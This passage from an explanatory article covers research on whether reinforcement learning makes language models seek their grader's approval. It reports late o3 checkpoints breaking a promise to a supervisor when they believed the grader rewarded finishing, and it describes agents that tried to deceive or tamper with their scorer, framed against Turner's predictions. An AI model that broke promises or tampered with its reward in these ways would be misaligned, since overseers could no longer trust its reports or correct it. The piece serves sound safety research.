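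To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is the share of answers that have the feature among those from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is the same share for the copy that believes the other party does. Each term is the logarithm of the odds. If a model uses comprehensions in 60% of answers when it believes the grader likes them and in 40% when it believes the other party does, the gap is 0.41 − (−0.41), about 0.81. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. Using odds lets the researchers compare rarely used features with ones used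 nearly always.

They checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had learned to please. A version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

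Across the o3 checkpoints, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during reinforcement learning, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style. The gap changed relatively little in comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leadership. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

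| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

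This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on beliefs about a grader whose scores it can't see. In these tests, the model saw no scores but acted on what it had read about the grader, even when that conflicted with what its developers wanted.

The result covers only the kinds of task the researchers tried, and only checkpoints that had received no safety training and so differ from any released model. The documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below where it started. The result also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and Højmark's team doesn't claim that it does.

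### Turner's two predictions

Turner has set out what evidence would prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a credible result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
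2. This comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task doesn't count.

His second prediction is about where such behaviour would come from. It would fail only if the first prediction failed and researchers also showed that the result holds for a model trained without any AI-related text, that it persists when they reliably remove stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or that it arose from reinforcement learning alone and not from the model's idea of what a misaligned AI would do.

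The o3 experiment comes closest to meeting the first condition. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task finished, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task undone. An honest model would have done the same, so this doesn't establish that o3 chose reward over the task. The experiment also used only two scenarios, both about honesty, rather than varied tasks. In other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below 70%. The promise experiment does better on the second condition, because OpenAI's training aimed at ordinary capabilities and the documents contained neither instructions nor demonstrations. It doesn't address the third, since the model had no chance to interfere with its reward.

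The agents in the Hugging Face case come closest to meeting the third condition, because many of them worked on ways to deceive or tamper with their scorer. But the agents who began this work usually had no honest way to succeed, so they weren't choosing reward over a finished task. METR didn't measure how often they would have made that choice. Denison's model had a clear opportunity to tamper but almost never did.

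None of these results bears on the second prediction. Tice and colleagues trained models on text without discussions of AI, and those models would be a natural place to start testing it, but the team didn't train them further with reinforcement learning against hidden tests.

The first prediction also doesn't cover every way of optimizing reward. Under Turner's 2022 definition, a reward optimizer doesn't have to tamper with the mechanism that computes the reward. He acknowledges that an agent could instead choose each action because it expects a high score, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. A model could therefore follow its imagined grader on every task, as the late o3 checkpoint did on some, without disproving the prediction. Keeping the grader in a separate sandbox makes that outcome more likely, because it removes the opportunity to tamper without changing the motive.
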